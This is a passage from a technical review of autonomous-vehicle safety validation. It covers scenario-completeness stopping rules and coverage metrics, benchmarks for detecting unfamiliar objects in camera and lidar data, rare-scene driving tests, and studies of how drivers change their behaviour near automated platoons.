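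Some recent work tries to calculate how much earlier evidence still counts after the software or the operating context changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods for reusing evidence after a software change if the assessor can assume that the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers a move to a new operating context. In its worked example, adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total in the new context, against 14% in the old one, so the assessor is 90% sure that the new context is no more dangerous than the old. With 200 failure-free scenarios from the new context, adding 1,000 from the old one raises her confidence in the vehicle from 84.4% to 89.9%. Beyond that, further scenarios from the old context add almost nothing. The level at which her confidence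 stops rising depends on her prior beliefs, including how sure she is of that assumption, which she can't test by driving in the old context.

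## What recorded driving shows about the completeness of scenario sets

In World A of the previous section, a tester soon meets every type of hazard, while in World B she keeps meeting new ones. Several research groups have looked for a similar pattern by sorting recordings of real traffic into scenario types, such as overtaking or following another car, and asking how much driving it takes before new types stop appearing. Most of these types are harmless, so the results measure the variety of traffic in general and only indirectly the variety of hazards.

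### When a tester can stop collecting

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt et al., 2019) treats the question of whether recorded driving contains every scenario type as a coupon collector's problem. An example of this problem is working out how many pictures of football players a child must buy to have one of each. Here each scenario type is a player, and each recorded scenario is one purchase.

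The tester counts how often each scenario type occurs in her recordings. She then adds an imaginary type, gives it a frequency of her choice, and scales the other frequencies down so that the total stays at 100%. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. If 95% of the simulated collections are complete after S draws, and her real log contains more than S scenarios, she concludes with 95% confidence that she hasn't missed a type as common as the imaginary one.

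In one example, a log holds 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. To rule out with 99% confidence a missing type that has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 46,561 scenarios, so the log is large enough and she can stop. For a frequency of 1 in 100,000, she would need 512,982.

Hauer and colleagues used four logs and invented three of them, including that one. The fourth came from data collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation, which other researchers had sorted by hand into six types. Hauer and colleagues note that this kind of sorting prevents the discovery of new types. Their paper therefore provides a stopping rule but hardly any evidence about real roads.

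Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted 14,058 three-second scenarios, each containing the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. A neural network sorted them into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table shows how many scenarios a tester needs to rule out a missing type with 95% confidence, depending on how rare that type is.

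| Scheme | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 types, U.S. data (Hauer and colleagues) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 types, invented city (Hauer and colleagues) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| 64 types, German motorways (Roßberg and colleagues) | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 types, German motorways (Roßberg and colleagues) | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 types, German motorways (Roßberg and colleagues) | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

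By this rule, the 14,058 German scenarios are enough for only one German entry in the table, the 64-category scheme at the 1 in 1,000 level.

Many of the entries can be estimated without a simulation, because a tester needs about 3/p scenarios for a 95% chance of meeting a type with frequency p. The factor of three is the same as in the mileage formula. The large exceptions occur where the scheme already contains types rarer than the imaginary one. The invented city has fifteen types with frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. The finer German schemes probably contain categories with only one example among the 9,841 training scenarios, and a tester would need about 29,500 scenarios for a 95% chance of meeting a particular one of them.

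Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer schemes need more data, whereas Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of types made no difference. The two results are compatible because the amount of data needed depends on how rare the types are, and a finer scheme usually contains rarer ones. But a tester who has already recorded a rare type doesn't need to wait for it to occur again, so part of the rule's extra data requirement for fine schemes looks like an artefact of the method.

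The German figures are also rough. Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations because their formula required trillions, and they describe the results as approximations. The standard deviation they report for the 35,773 in the table is about 6,200. They also balanced the data so that keeping lane, moving left and moving right were about equally common, which is a more serious problem that they don't discuss. Real drivers mostly stay in their lane, so a frequency of 1 in 1,000 in this dataset isn't 1 in 1,000 on the motorway. The rule also requires independent samples, but vehicles filmed by one drone in one traffic jam are not independent.

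Even with perfect data, the rule deals with only one missing type at a time. Suppose that 1,000 types each make up 1 in 100,000 scenarios, or 1% of scenarios together. After 50,000 scenarios, the tester would still be missing about 600 of these types, each too rare for the 1 in 10,000 test to exclude. The Good-Turing estimate, which neither group calculated, would reveal the problem because about 300 types would appear in her log exactly once.

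### Who draws up the list

A completeness figure always refers to a list of scenario types, and somebody has to choose that list or the method that produces it. The software used by Roßberg and colleagues assigns each scenario to the nearest of a fixed number of categories, so once the network is trained, no recording can count as a new type. A car reversing along the hard shoulder would go into whichever category it resembled most.

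Work from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, shows the effect of the list most clearly. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used the same highD recordings, which contain more than 40,000 km of driving at six sites. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the "ego vehicle", the one from whose position they describe the traffic, and extracted about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "approaching slower vehicle".

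About 75% of the moments in the recordings fell into at least one category. In the other 25%, either no other vehicle was near the ego vehicle or none nearby was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that a scheme with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also reach 100%.

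De Gelder and colleagues chose their measures to meet two conditions from earlier work on testing robots: a measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. They therefore reject some older measures, including a count of the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a recording, because nobody knows how many sequences exist. The conditions make sense for managing a test programme, but a percentage requires a known total, and nobody knows the total for public roads. Any measure that meets the conditions can therefore only track progress through a closed list. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, by which they mean that no relevant detail is missing, and leave the measurement of completeness to future research. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, propose a way to argue for completeness,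 which may be more realistic than measuring it.

### One cut-in at two levels of detail

De Gelder and colleagues found 2,992 cut-ins, in which another vehicle changes lane and ends up directly in front of the ego vehicle. If all cut-ins count as one category, the first fills it and the other 2,991 add nothing to the completeness score.

A more detailed description might add that a third vehicle is alongside on the left, so the ego vehicle can't swerve that way. Only 161 of the cut-ins fit. The description could also require that some nearby vehicle is braking, which is true of 60% of all the cut-ins, and that one is at least 5 metres per second slower than the ego vehicle, which is true of 45%. If these features were independent, about 44 cut-ins would have all three. Dividing those by gap size and ego-vehicle speed, with ten bands for each, leaves an average of less than half a recording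 per combination, so most combinations would be empty. The description still omits rain, darkness and trailers. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that the number of combinations makes exhaustive testing infeasible.

The choice between the coarse and fine schemes matters for safety because an ADS that avoids collisions by swerving might handle thousands of cut-ins but fail when the left lane is occupied. A tester using the coarse scheme would already have marked cut-ins as covered, while one using the fine scheme would see that cut-ins with an occupied left lane were missing, along with a huge number of other gaps, most of them harmless.

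Roßberg and colleagues measured part of this trade-off. They checked whether scenarios in the same category led to the same next manoeuvre, using a score that is 0 when they always do and 1.585 when the three possible manoeuvres are equally likely. On new data, the score fell from 0.56 with 64 categories to 0.35 with 253. They found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. A scheme designed for safety would also have to group scenarios by how a particular ADS responds to them, which traffic recordings alone don't show.

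### Generating the scenarios that recordings lack

Makers can fill some gaps with artificial scenarios. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) describes a way to create critical motorway scenarios by sampling from recorded ones, to address the range of "unknown unsafe" scenarios. Varying a recording can produce a closer or faster cut-in than any recorded, but like adversarial testing, it can't produce a new kind of object.

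Birkemeyer and colleagues, whose review of 159 articles was discussed earlier, checked how much of the world such methods include. They divided a scene into five levels: the course and surface of the road, its equipment (such as signs and lights), temporary changes (such as construction sites), moving road users, and weather. Moving road users received the most attention and temporary changes the least. Some approaches addressed all five levels, but the reviewers found something missing from every automated approach, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, a defective bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes or snow.

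They conclude that no automated approach covers the real world, but that covering a delimited ODD is possible. The first conclusion is much better supported, since one missing motorbike is enough to refute a claim of completeness. Supporting the second would require a full list of what can occur in the ODD, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

Each technique for reducing the number of unknown hazardous scenarios has a different weakness. Optimisers are good at finding dangerous scenarios, but they can get stuck near one and miss others elsewhere. Systematic combination explores more widely but doesn't target dangerous scenarios, and methods based on recordings are realistic but depend heavily on the data. Birkemeyer and colleagues found no technique that both covers an ODD and concentrates on hazardous behaviour, and they recommend combining several. They also suggest scoring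 scenario sets by mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately insert errors into the ADS and count how many the tests detect. This would avoid relying on scenario categories, but the score would depend on which errors the engineers thought to insert.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares test methods and finds that many are not both effective and valid. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, knew of no commonly accepted method for systematically finding unknown unsafe scenarios, especially in cities. They add that most work on extracting scenarios from data concerns motorways, although nearly 70% of the reported injury accidents in Germany from 2016 to 2020 happened in urban areas.

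Industry practice doesn't seem to be ahead of the literature. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. None reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Two described a saturation criterion, under which testing continues until enough mileage has accumulated and the vehicle's behaviour stays consistent with expectations. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said time and resources influence how much they test. Nine people, seven of them recruited through existing contacts, can't represent the industry, but it would be surprising if all nine had overlooked a standard method.

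### Searching for an unknown triggering condition

Engineers can start from the perception system's mistakes and look for conditions that explain them, instead of sorting traffic. Adee, Gansch and colleagues did this at Bosch with lidar recordings, mostly from European motorways (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2021).

Two experts listed the conditions they expected to make the lidar system miss an object, such as reflections or another object blocking the view. They arranged these in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, and estimated the probabilities from 80% of the data. They then used the network to calculate the probability of the observed outcome for every object in the remaining 20%. If an unusually large share of the objects in a scene had improbable outcomes, the software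 flagged the scene for the experts. It flagged 3.7% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to examine.

The experts examined 62 flagged scenes from the run they analysed for missed objects. They suggested a new condition for 33 and could not explain the other 29. Their suggestions included dense traffic, unusual vehicle dimensions and cars loaded on a trailer. They added some of these conditions to the network and repeated the test. Adding traffic density reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25% for missed objects and about 50% for blocked views, so they accepted it as a triggering condition. Adding the vehicle's state (parked, stopped or moving) increased the number by 29%, so they rejected it. They could not resolve the difference between motorways and cities because the data contained 199,645 points from motorways and only 863 from urban roads.

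The method found that traffic density was missing from the experts' model, which none of the completeness scores above could have done. But traffic density is an unsurprising factor, and the more unusual suggestion, cars on a trailer, went untested because nobody had labelled the data for it. The method also works only for labelled objects, since otherwise there is no record that the lidar missed them. If a condition is common in the data used to build the network, its effects may look normal and go undetected. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that even after several rounds, it remains difficult to argue that the resulting model is complete.

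### What the recordings leave out

Recordings are most useful for finding specific gaps. De Gelder and colleagues counted only 12 scenarios that combine a lane change by the ego vehicle, another vehicle behind it in the next lane, and a nearby vehicle moving to the right. A company that considers this combination important can then collect more examples of it. The count applies only to six stretches of German motorway during the periods when drones recorded them. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to include the scenarios common in mountains.

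More driving in the right places would fix that, but no recording can contain something that didn't exist when it was made. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of e-scooters, which were an edge case when they were introduced because they were new, even if they weren't rare. A log that ended the month before would contain none, and the coupon collector's calculation would have given no warning of them. The same is true of a traffic rule passed after the recording.

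Recordings of human drivers also don't show the effects of an ADS's own driving, such as how people behind it react when it stops where a human would have continued. Hauer and colleagues describe a related problem with replaying recordings as tests. In their example, one version of an ADS moves into a gap between two cars and comes too close to one of them, so the test reveals a fault. A more cautious version never changes lane, so the same recording no longer tests a lane change.

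## Experiments with objects and scenes a system has not seen

A scenario set could safely leave out many objects if the vehicle's software detected anything unfamiliar and responded sensibly to it. For example, the vehicle would stop for a sofa on the motorway even if its engineers had never thought of one. Researchers test for this ability by giving driving software objects and scenes absent from its training data, then measuring how often it misses them and how often it raises a false alarm.

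Unexpected objects already cause harm when humans drive. Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

### How an unfamiliar object leads to a failure

Perception software commonly sorts each pixel of an image, or each point of a lidar scan, into one of a fixed list of classes. Many research models use the 19 classes of the urban driving dataset Cityscapes, which include road, car and person. The list has no "none of these" class, so the software has to give a new kind of object one of the existing labels.

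If the software labels an unfamiliar object as "road", it has missed the object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a standard lidar model labelling an armchair in the roadway as part of the road surface. A vehicle that relied on this model alone could drive into the armchair. In other cases, the software detects the object but mislabels it. A model that Nekrasov and colleagues tested labelled a chair as "other vehicle" with high certainty, and large unfamiliar objects were often labelled as vehicles or pedestrians. An automated car would probably brake for a chair labelled as a vehicle, but it might then wait for it to move.

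A vehicle can also detect an object correctly and still respond badly. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, point out that an animal on the road requires a different response than lost cargo does. They find little research on how detecting an unknown object should change a vehicle's plans, and most experiments test only detection.

### Ways to detect the unfamiliar

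The simplest signal that an object is unfamiliar is low confidence from the classifier. A network gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A low top probability suggests an unfamiliar object, but the conversion keeps only the differences between the scores. Raw scores of 12, 4 and 3 for car, truck and bus give 99.95% confidence in "car", and so do scores of 2, −6 and −7, although a top score of 2 is much weaker evidence of a car. The MaxLogit method uses the highest raw score instead, and Shoeb and colleagues found that it works much better.

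With an ensemble, engineers train several networks on the same task and look for disagreement. Suppose that two networks each give 50% to "car" and 50% to "van". They agree that the object is ambiguous, perhaps because it is small and far away. If one network is certain of a car and the other is certain of a van, the average is still 50% each, but the networks have evidently learned too little about such objects to agree. The total uncertainty is the sum of two parts:

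uncertainty of the averaged prediction = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

In an ensemble of networks, only disagreement between the networks points to an unfamiliar object. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because engineers use a single network, running it many times with random parts switched off. Neither method helps when all the networks or runs make the same confident mistake.

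Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. A network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, its features, and patches that look alike get similar numbers. PixOOD, described in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), stores 1,000 typical feature lists for each class. It combines the patch's distance to the nearest list with the classifier's score, and flags the patch if it fits no class well. Rare examples of familiar things, such as an odd-looking truck, can cause false alarms because they may also lie far from the training data.

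A reconstruction detector generates an image from the labels the software has assigned and compares it with the camera's image. If the software has labelled an armchair as road, the generator draws road in its place, and the difference reveals the armchair. The method is slow because it takes several processing steps, and complex textures can cause false alarms.

Engineers can also detect obstacles without classifying them. They remove the lidar points that belong to the ground, group the remaining points into clusters, and treat every cluster as an obstacle. An occupancy network instead divides the space around the vehicle into cells and predicts which ones are full. These methods come closest to the vehicle imagined earlier, which stops for anything solid in its path. But Nekrasov and colleagues note that methods for removing the ground are sensitive to their settings and miss many smaller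 objects. Occupancy networks also learn from data, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that models of this kind may miss rare objects.

Finally, engineers can train a detector on stand-ins for unknown objects, for example by pasting animals or furniture from other image collections into street scenes. This method, called outlier exposure, improves the scores considerably, but Shoeb and colleagues ask whether an object still counts as unknown once the model has trained on others like it.

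### How well the detectors work on camera images

The standard measures in these tests are the false-alarm rate and average precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged pixels belong to unknown objects. A perfect detector would have a false-alarm rate of 0% and an average precision of 100%.

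Shoeb and colleagues compared published detectors on two benchmarks. The Obstacle Track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 different obstacles. Their version of Lost and Found has 1,043 test images with seven categories of obstacle, in conditions that closely match the training data. The table gives average precision, then the false-alarm rate, both in per cent.

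| Detector | Signal | Obstacle Track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | classifier confidence | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Ensemble | uncertainty across several networks | 1.1 / 77.2 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
| Embedding density | distance from training features | 0.8 / 46.4 | 61.7 / 10.4 |
| Image resynthesis | reconstruction error | 37.7 / 4.7 | 57.1 / 8.8 |
| PixOOD | distance and classifier score | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
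| RbA with outlier exposure | no known class claims the pixel | 95.1 / 0.08 | 79.3 / 22.6 |

The best detectors far outperform the early ones, but the ranking changes with the benchmark. RbA has the lowest false-alarm rate on the Obstacle Track, yet it flags more than a fifth of the ordinary pixels on Lost and Found. Embedding density works tolerably in familiar conditions but almost not at all on the Obstacle Track, probably because it also scores snow and darkness as unfamiliar. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a detector that scores well in one city will do so in another.

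Pixel scores also favour large objects. RbA scores only 57 out of 100 on the Obstacle Track under a metric that counts whole obstacles. Shoeb and colleagues criticise the benchmark for discarding predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels, which hides small false alarms and denies detectors credit for finding small debris.

Both benchmarks score detectors only on the road area. De Martino and colleagues tested a smaller version of PixOOD on Lost and Found with and without this restriction. Inside the road area, average precision was 87.5% and the false-alarm rate was 1.8%. On the full image, average precision fell to 0.2% and the false-alarm rate rose to 70.5%, because the detector flagged much of the buildings, plants and sky. Restricting the alarm to the road is sensible, since a vehicle doesn't have to brake for an unfamiliar building beside it. But the vehicle then needs other software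 to find the road, and that software may also fail in an unfamiliar scene.

Large pre-trained vision models don't solve the problem by themselves. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 61.6% for a detector that used such a model without further training, compared with 2.1% for the best specially trained detector. Both rates are for *RoadAnomaly*, an older benchmark with only 60 images.

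### Chairs and buckets in lidar scans

Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU benchmark to test how well detectors find unfamiliar objects in lidar scans. They put buckets, chairs, surfboards and other objects on quiet roads, with spotters watching for traffic, and drove past at up to 50 km/h. A scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to the unfamiliar object. They scored only objects within 50 metres that had at least five points. The last column of the table gives the share of objects that each detector outlined well enough to count as found.

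| Detector | Average precision | False-alarm rate | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.95% | 81.5% | 26.1% |
| Ensemble | 5.2% | 58.1% | 16.8% |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 61.3% | 3.3% | 25.6% |

In about a year, the best average precision rose twelvefold and the false-alarm rate fell from 58% to 3.3%, but the share of objects found didn't improve on MaxLogit's. That share somewhat overstates the danger, because an object counts as found only if the predicted region and the true one overlap by at least half. A vehicle might brake for a chair even if the software outlined only its back. But a 3.3% false-alarm rate still means 3,300 false points in a scan of 100,000. If the real object has 50 points, there are about 70 false points for every true one at that threshold.

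Li and colleagues trained their detector on artificial lumps, made by raising random patches of road in the lidar data. The lumps don't look like chairs or surfboards, but training on them alone gave an average precision of 67% on the validation set, compared with 2% for training on real leftover objects such as rubbish bins and parking meters. A varied set of crude shapes evidently prepared the detector for new objects better than a few realistic ones did. This is evidence against the pessimistic assumption in World B that each repair removes only one type of hazard, at least for solid objects on a road surface.

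### What a false alarm per thousand frames means in an hour

Benchmarks measure false pixels or points, not the false stops that passengers would notice. De Martino and colleagues aim for 25 frames per second, or 90,000 frames an hour. At that rate, a detector that raises a false alarm in one frame out of 1,000 would do so in 90 frames an hour.

False alarms often persist from frame to frame, since a shadow or a patch of new asphalt looks much the same in the next frame. Ignoring any alarm that lasts less than five frames would therefore remove fewer of them than if the errors were independent, in which case it would remove nearly all. It would also delay the response to a real object by a fifth of a second, or about 4 metres at 45 miles per hour. If each false alarm lasts a second, the 90 frames make up 3.6 separate alarms an hour. To get down to one such alarm in 100 hours, the detector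 could make a false detection in no more than one frame in 360,000.

If a truly unknown obstacle blocked the vehicle's path once every 100 hours, a rate of 3.6 false alarms an hour would mean 360 false alarms for each real obstacle. A vehicle that braked hard every time would risk rear-end collisions, and one that asked a remote assistant for help every time would need many assistants. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Shoeb and colleagues add that makers have few labelled examples of unknown objects for choosing a threshold, and that small changes to it can greatly affect some detectors.

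None of these benchmarks reports false alarms per hour, and the pixel rates can't be converted into that figure, because a rate of 0.1% could mean a few stray pixels in every frame or a large phantom obstacle in one frame out of hundreds. Speed also matters. The original PixOOD program processed about four frames per second on a computer suitable for vehicles, even with the smaller vision model. De Martino and colleagues raised this to 75, but they measured that speed on images 640 pixels wide and the accuracy on Lost and Found on images 2,048 pixels wide.

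### Driving through rare scenes

Other experiments test the whole driving task in rare scenes. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 segments of Waymo's driving, about 12 hours, showing situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of driving time, collecting them took at least 40,000 hours of recordings. *WOD-E2E* scores a model's planned path using human raters' judgements.

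For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. They compared older end-to-end models, which turn camera images directly into a path, with models that first write out their reasoning. On a score where higher is better, the three older models averaged 2.7 to 3.5. Three of the four reasoning models built for driving scored 3.9 to 5.1, and the fourth scored 3.1. General-purpose models with no special training for driving scored 3.6 to 4.2.

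Broad knowledge therefore seems to help in rare scenes. But most averages lay between 3 and 5, levels that correspond to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. The models were not trained on this dataset, so part of the older models' difficulty may come from unfamiliar cameras rather than unfamiliar events.

The reasoning models often produced a suitable written action but planned a different one. In one case, the written reasoning was that the right side of the lane was closed and the vehicle would slow down and steer left, but the planned path went straight on at the same speed. Depending on the model, the written and planned actions differed in 50% to 97% of the scenarios. When they differed, the written action was usually better. Replacing the reasoning with nonsense changed the planned path only a little, so a sensible written explanation is poor evidence that the vehicle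 will act sensibly.

Wagner and colleagues regard decisions in rare situations, rather than perception, as the main obstacle to automated driving. The lidar results suggest that perceiving unfamiliar objects is also still a problem, though a deployed vehicle combines several sensors and may do better than a research model that uses only one.

Which scenes count as rare depends on who selects them. *SteerVLA* (2026) tests a model that combines vision and language on 11 categories from an existing simulator benchmark, chosen as "what we believe to be the long-tail subset". *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract the elements of each scene from written annotations, scores each element by how seldom it appears, and checks the top-ranked scenes by hand. This method finds scenes that are rare within existing data, but it gives no score to an object that no annotator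 described.

### When every reading looks normal

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, reserve the term "unknown unknown" for situations that were absent from development and testing and that change the system's underlying dynamics without shifting the distribution of the data. On a slippery road, for example, the brake pressure and the speed may each stay within their usual range, while the same pressure slows the car less than it should. This definition is much narrower than the usual one. It excludes a sofa on the motorway, because the sofa makes the camera images unusual.

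Their detector models the system with a short equation for how its variables change over time. It estimates the equation's coefficients from normal operation, re-estimates them from each new stretch of data, and raises an alarm if they leave their normal range. In the braking example, the coefficient linking pressure to deceleration would fall.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks. According to Papernotes' summary of the study, six are simulations of drones, an aircraft and automated insulin delivery, and two use real recordings of a blocked drug-delivery tube and of epileptic seizures. None involves a road vehicle. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty data that the detector flags.

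| Benchmark | Best existing detector | Banerjee and Gupta |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with a stuck control surface | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| Drone under electromagnetic attack | 36.0 | 96.5 |
| Faulty insulin cartridge | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| Blocked drug-delivery tube | 57.9 | 70.0 |
| Epileptic seizures | 33.1 | 69.0 |

Existing detectors missed much of what happened in the drone and insulin tests but detected the stuck control surface fairly well. Their published scores were higher partly because of two scoring practices. The first, "point adjustment", gives a detector credit for a whole fault if it flags any moment of it, even if the alarm comes too late to help. The second was tuning alarm thresholds on the test data. With both practices, even simple untrained rules could match the leading detectors.

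The claim that the data don't shift is based on a test that examines one variable at a time. But if the relation between brake pressure and deceleration changes, their joint distribution shifts, and a detector that modelled them together could in principle pick this up. The method suits systems that a short equation can describe. It could plausibly monitor a car's brakes or steering, but a junction with twenty road users has no such equation.

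### Scenes made by a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to an action. Some world models generate video, so engineers can use them to simulate the camera images an ADS receives as it drives. Engineers can request a scene that nobody has recorded. The scene can also change in response to the ADS braking or swerving, which a replayed recording can't do.

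The main objection, as with adversarial testing, is that such a model recombines what is already in its training data and prompts. An engineer who asks for a cow on a flooded motorway has already thought of that hazard. The objection is weaker when the model adds details that nobody requested, or when its makers trained it on general video, which may include objects that driving logs lack.

Wang and colleagues note that the value of evidence from a world model depends on how independent the model is of the system under test and how much of the operating domain its scenes cover. If engineers train the simulator and the ADS on the same recordings, both may lack the same objects, and the test won't expose the gap. Realistic images can conceal physical errors, such as a simulated car stopping as quickly on a road that looks wet as on a dry one. Testing with generated scenes, like other searches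 for failures, doesn't show how often an event occurs.

### Who chooses the unknown object

Researchers who test software on an unfamiliar object have to know what the object is, because they must place it, label it and check that it is missing from the training data. Nekrasov and colleagues picked objects that weren't on the label lists of two datasets. Of their 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects, they staged 68 and recorded two in ordinary traffic. Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, consider those scenes too simple. They instead inserted computer models of objects into real lidar scans, after removing any models that resembled a known class. About 40% of the scans in their easier set contain such an object, a far higher share than on any real road.

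These objects are new to the software but familiar to the researchers who chose them. The experiments can show whether a detector generalises beyond its training, and the better detectors clearly do. The experiments can't show how often a detector would miss unknown objects on real roads, because the researchers' selection isn't a random sample of the objects that turn up there. The Good-Turing estimate described earlier can't provide that rate either, because it also requires events sampled from traffic.

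A test is more realistic when the detector's developers have not seen the test objects. STU has an open validation set and a hidden test set. Li and colleagues' detector found 50.5% of the objects in the validation set but only 25.6% in the hidden one. MaxLogit found about 26% in both, so the hidden objects were probably not much harder in general. Li and colleagues' detector probably did worse on the hidden set because its developers had fitted their design to the objects they could see, as the maker of an ADS may do with its scenario set.

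Keeping test objects secret doesn't guarantee that they are new to the system. PixOOD relies on a vision model pre-trained on a huge image collection, which almost certainly included chairs and dogs even though the driving classes did not. The staged objects are also mostly static. Shoeb and colleagues explain that safety rules keep such recordings simple, with few moving or partly hidden objects, and Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left out collisions and unexpected behaviour by other drivers.

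## Studies of how drivers and pedestrians change their behaviour around automated vehicles

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people drive, walk or ride because automated vehicles are present. Researchers can test how a vehicle handles a chair in the road by putting one there, but they can't reproduce a habit of cutting in front of driverless taxis before those taxis are on the street, because nobody has the habit yet. Recordings made before a behaviour existed can't contain it, just as older recordings can't contain the first e-scooters. A maker that delays its release by a year will record that year's new scooters and road signs, but not how people respond to its own fleet.

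Makers know that people may adapt to automated vehicles, since researchers were running experiments on this more than a decade ago. Adaptation in general is therefore not an unknown unknown. But nobody knows in advance which habits people will form around a particular vehicle, and some of these may be dangerous in ways no one foresaw.

### Why people might behave differently

Drivers may copy automated vehicles. For example, people driving beside a platoon, a group of vehicles that follow one another very closely under automatic control, may start to treat such short gaps as normal. People may also trust an automated vehicle to brake in time and so leave it less room, without meaning to take advantage of it. Some may exploit its caution by pushing in because they expect it to give way. Others may misread it, for instance by following closely when it is about to brake for something a human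 driver would ignore.

Researchers can partly tell these mechanisms apart. Drivers can copy a platoon only if they see it, so a wall between the lanes should reduce copying. Exploitation requires people to recognise the vehicle as automated, and should be most common among those in a hurry. Trust should vary with what people have heard about the technology, and drivers who misread the vehicle should brake late and hard behind it. Alternatively, drivers may respond only to how smoothly a vehicle moves, in which case they would treat a smooth human driver the same way.

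### Copying the short gaps of platoons

Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, had thirty people follow a vehicle along a simulated motorway and measured their time headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next one reaching it. The platoons alongside kept headways of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds, about 8 or 39 metres at 100 km/h. Participants kept shorter headways next to the tighter platoons and spent more time below one second, which the researchers treated as a safety threshold. The effect did not carry over from one platoon condition to the other, so these drivers seem to have copied what they saw at the time without forming a habit.

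Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah (2021) had 34 drivers aged 20 to 30 drive in a simulator beside a lane reserved for automated vehicles. The drivers kept shorter headways when the lane was open to view than when a guardrail separated it from theirs. Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, point out that the guardrail partly hid the platoons of automated vehicles, which fits the explanation that drivers copy the short headways they see in platoons.

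Razmi Rad and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with 51 people and three kinds of traffic. One had no automated vehicles. In the other two, 43% of vehicles were automated and drove in platoons of two or three, either spread over all the lanes or confined to a dedicated lane. Participants' driving didn't change significantly when the platoons were spread out. Next to the dedicated lane, participants followed more closely and accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter when merging at on-ramps. However, participants couldn't tell which vehicles were automated when the platoons were spread out, whereas the researchers told them where to expect the platoons before the dedicated-lane drive. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how people drive around robotaxis, which anyone can recognise from their sensors and markings.

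Other findings are not entirely consistent with these. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* reports that headways did shorten as the share of automated vehicles rose, so it is unclear how many such vehicles it takes before drivers start copying them. In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (2021), people who had just used automation themselves followed more closely after taking back control, especially if the automation had kept a short headway, and seemed unaware of the change. This suggests that copying can continue, at least briefly, after the exposure ends.

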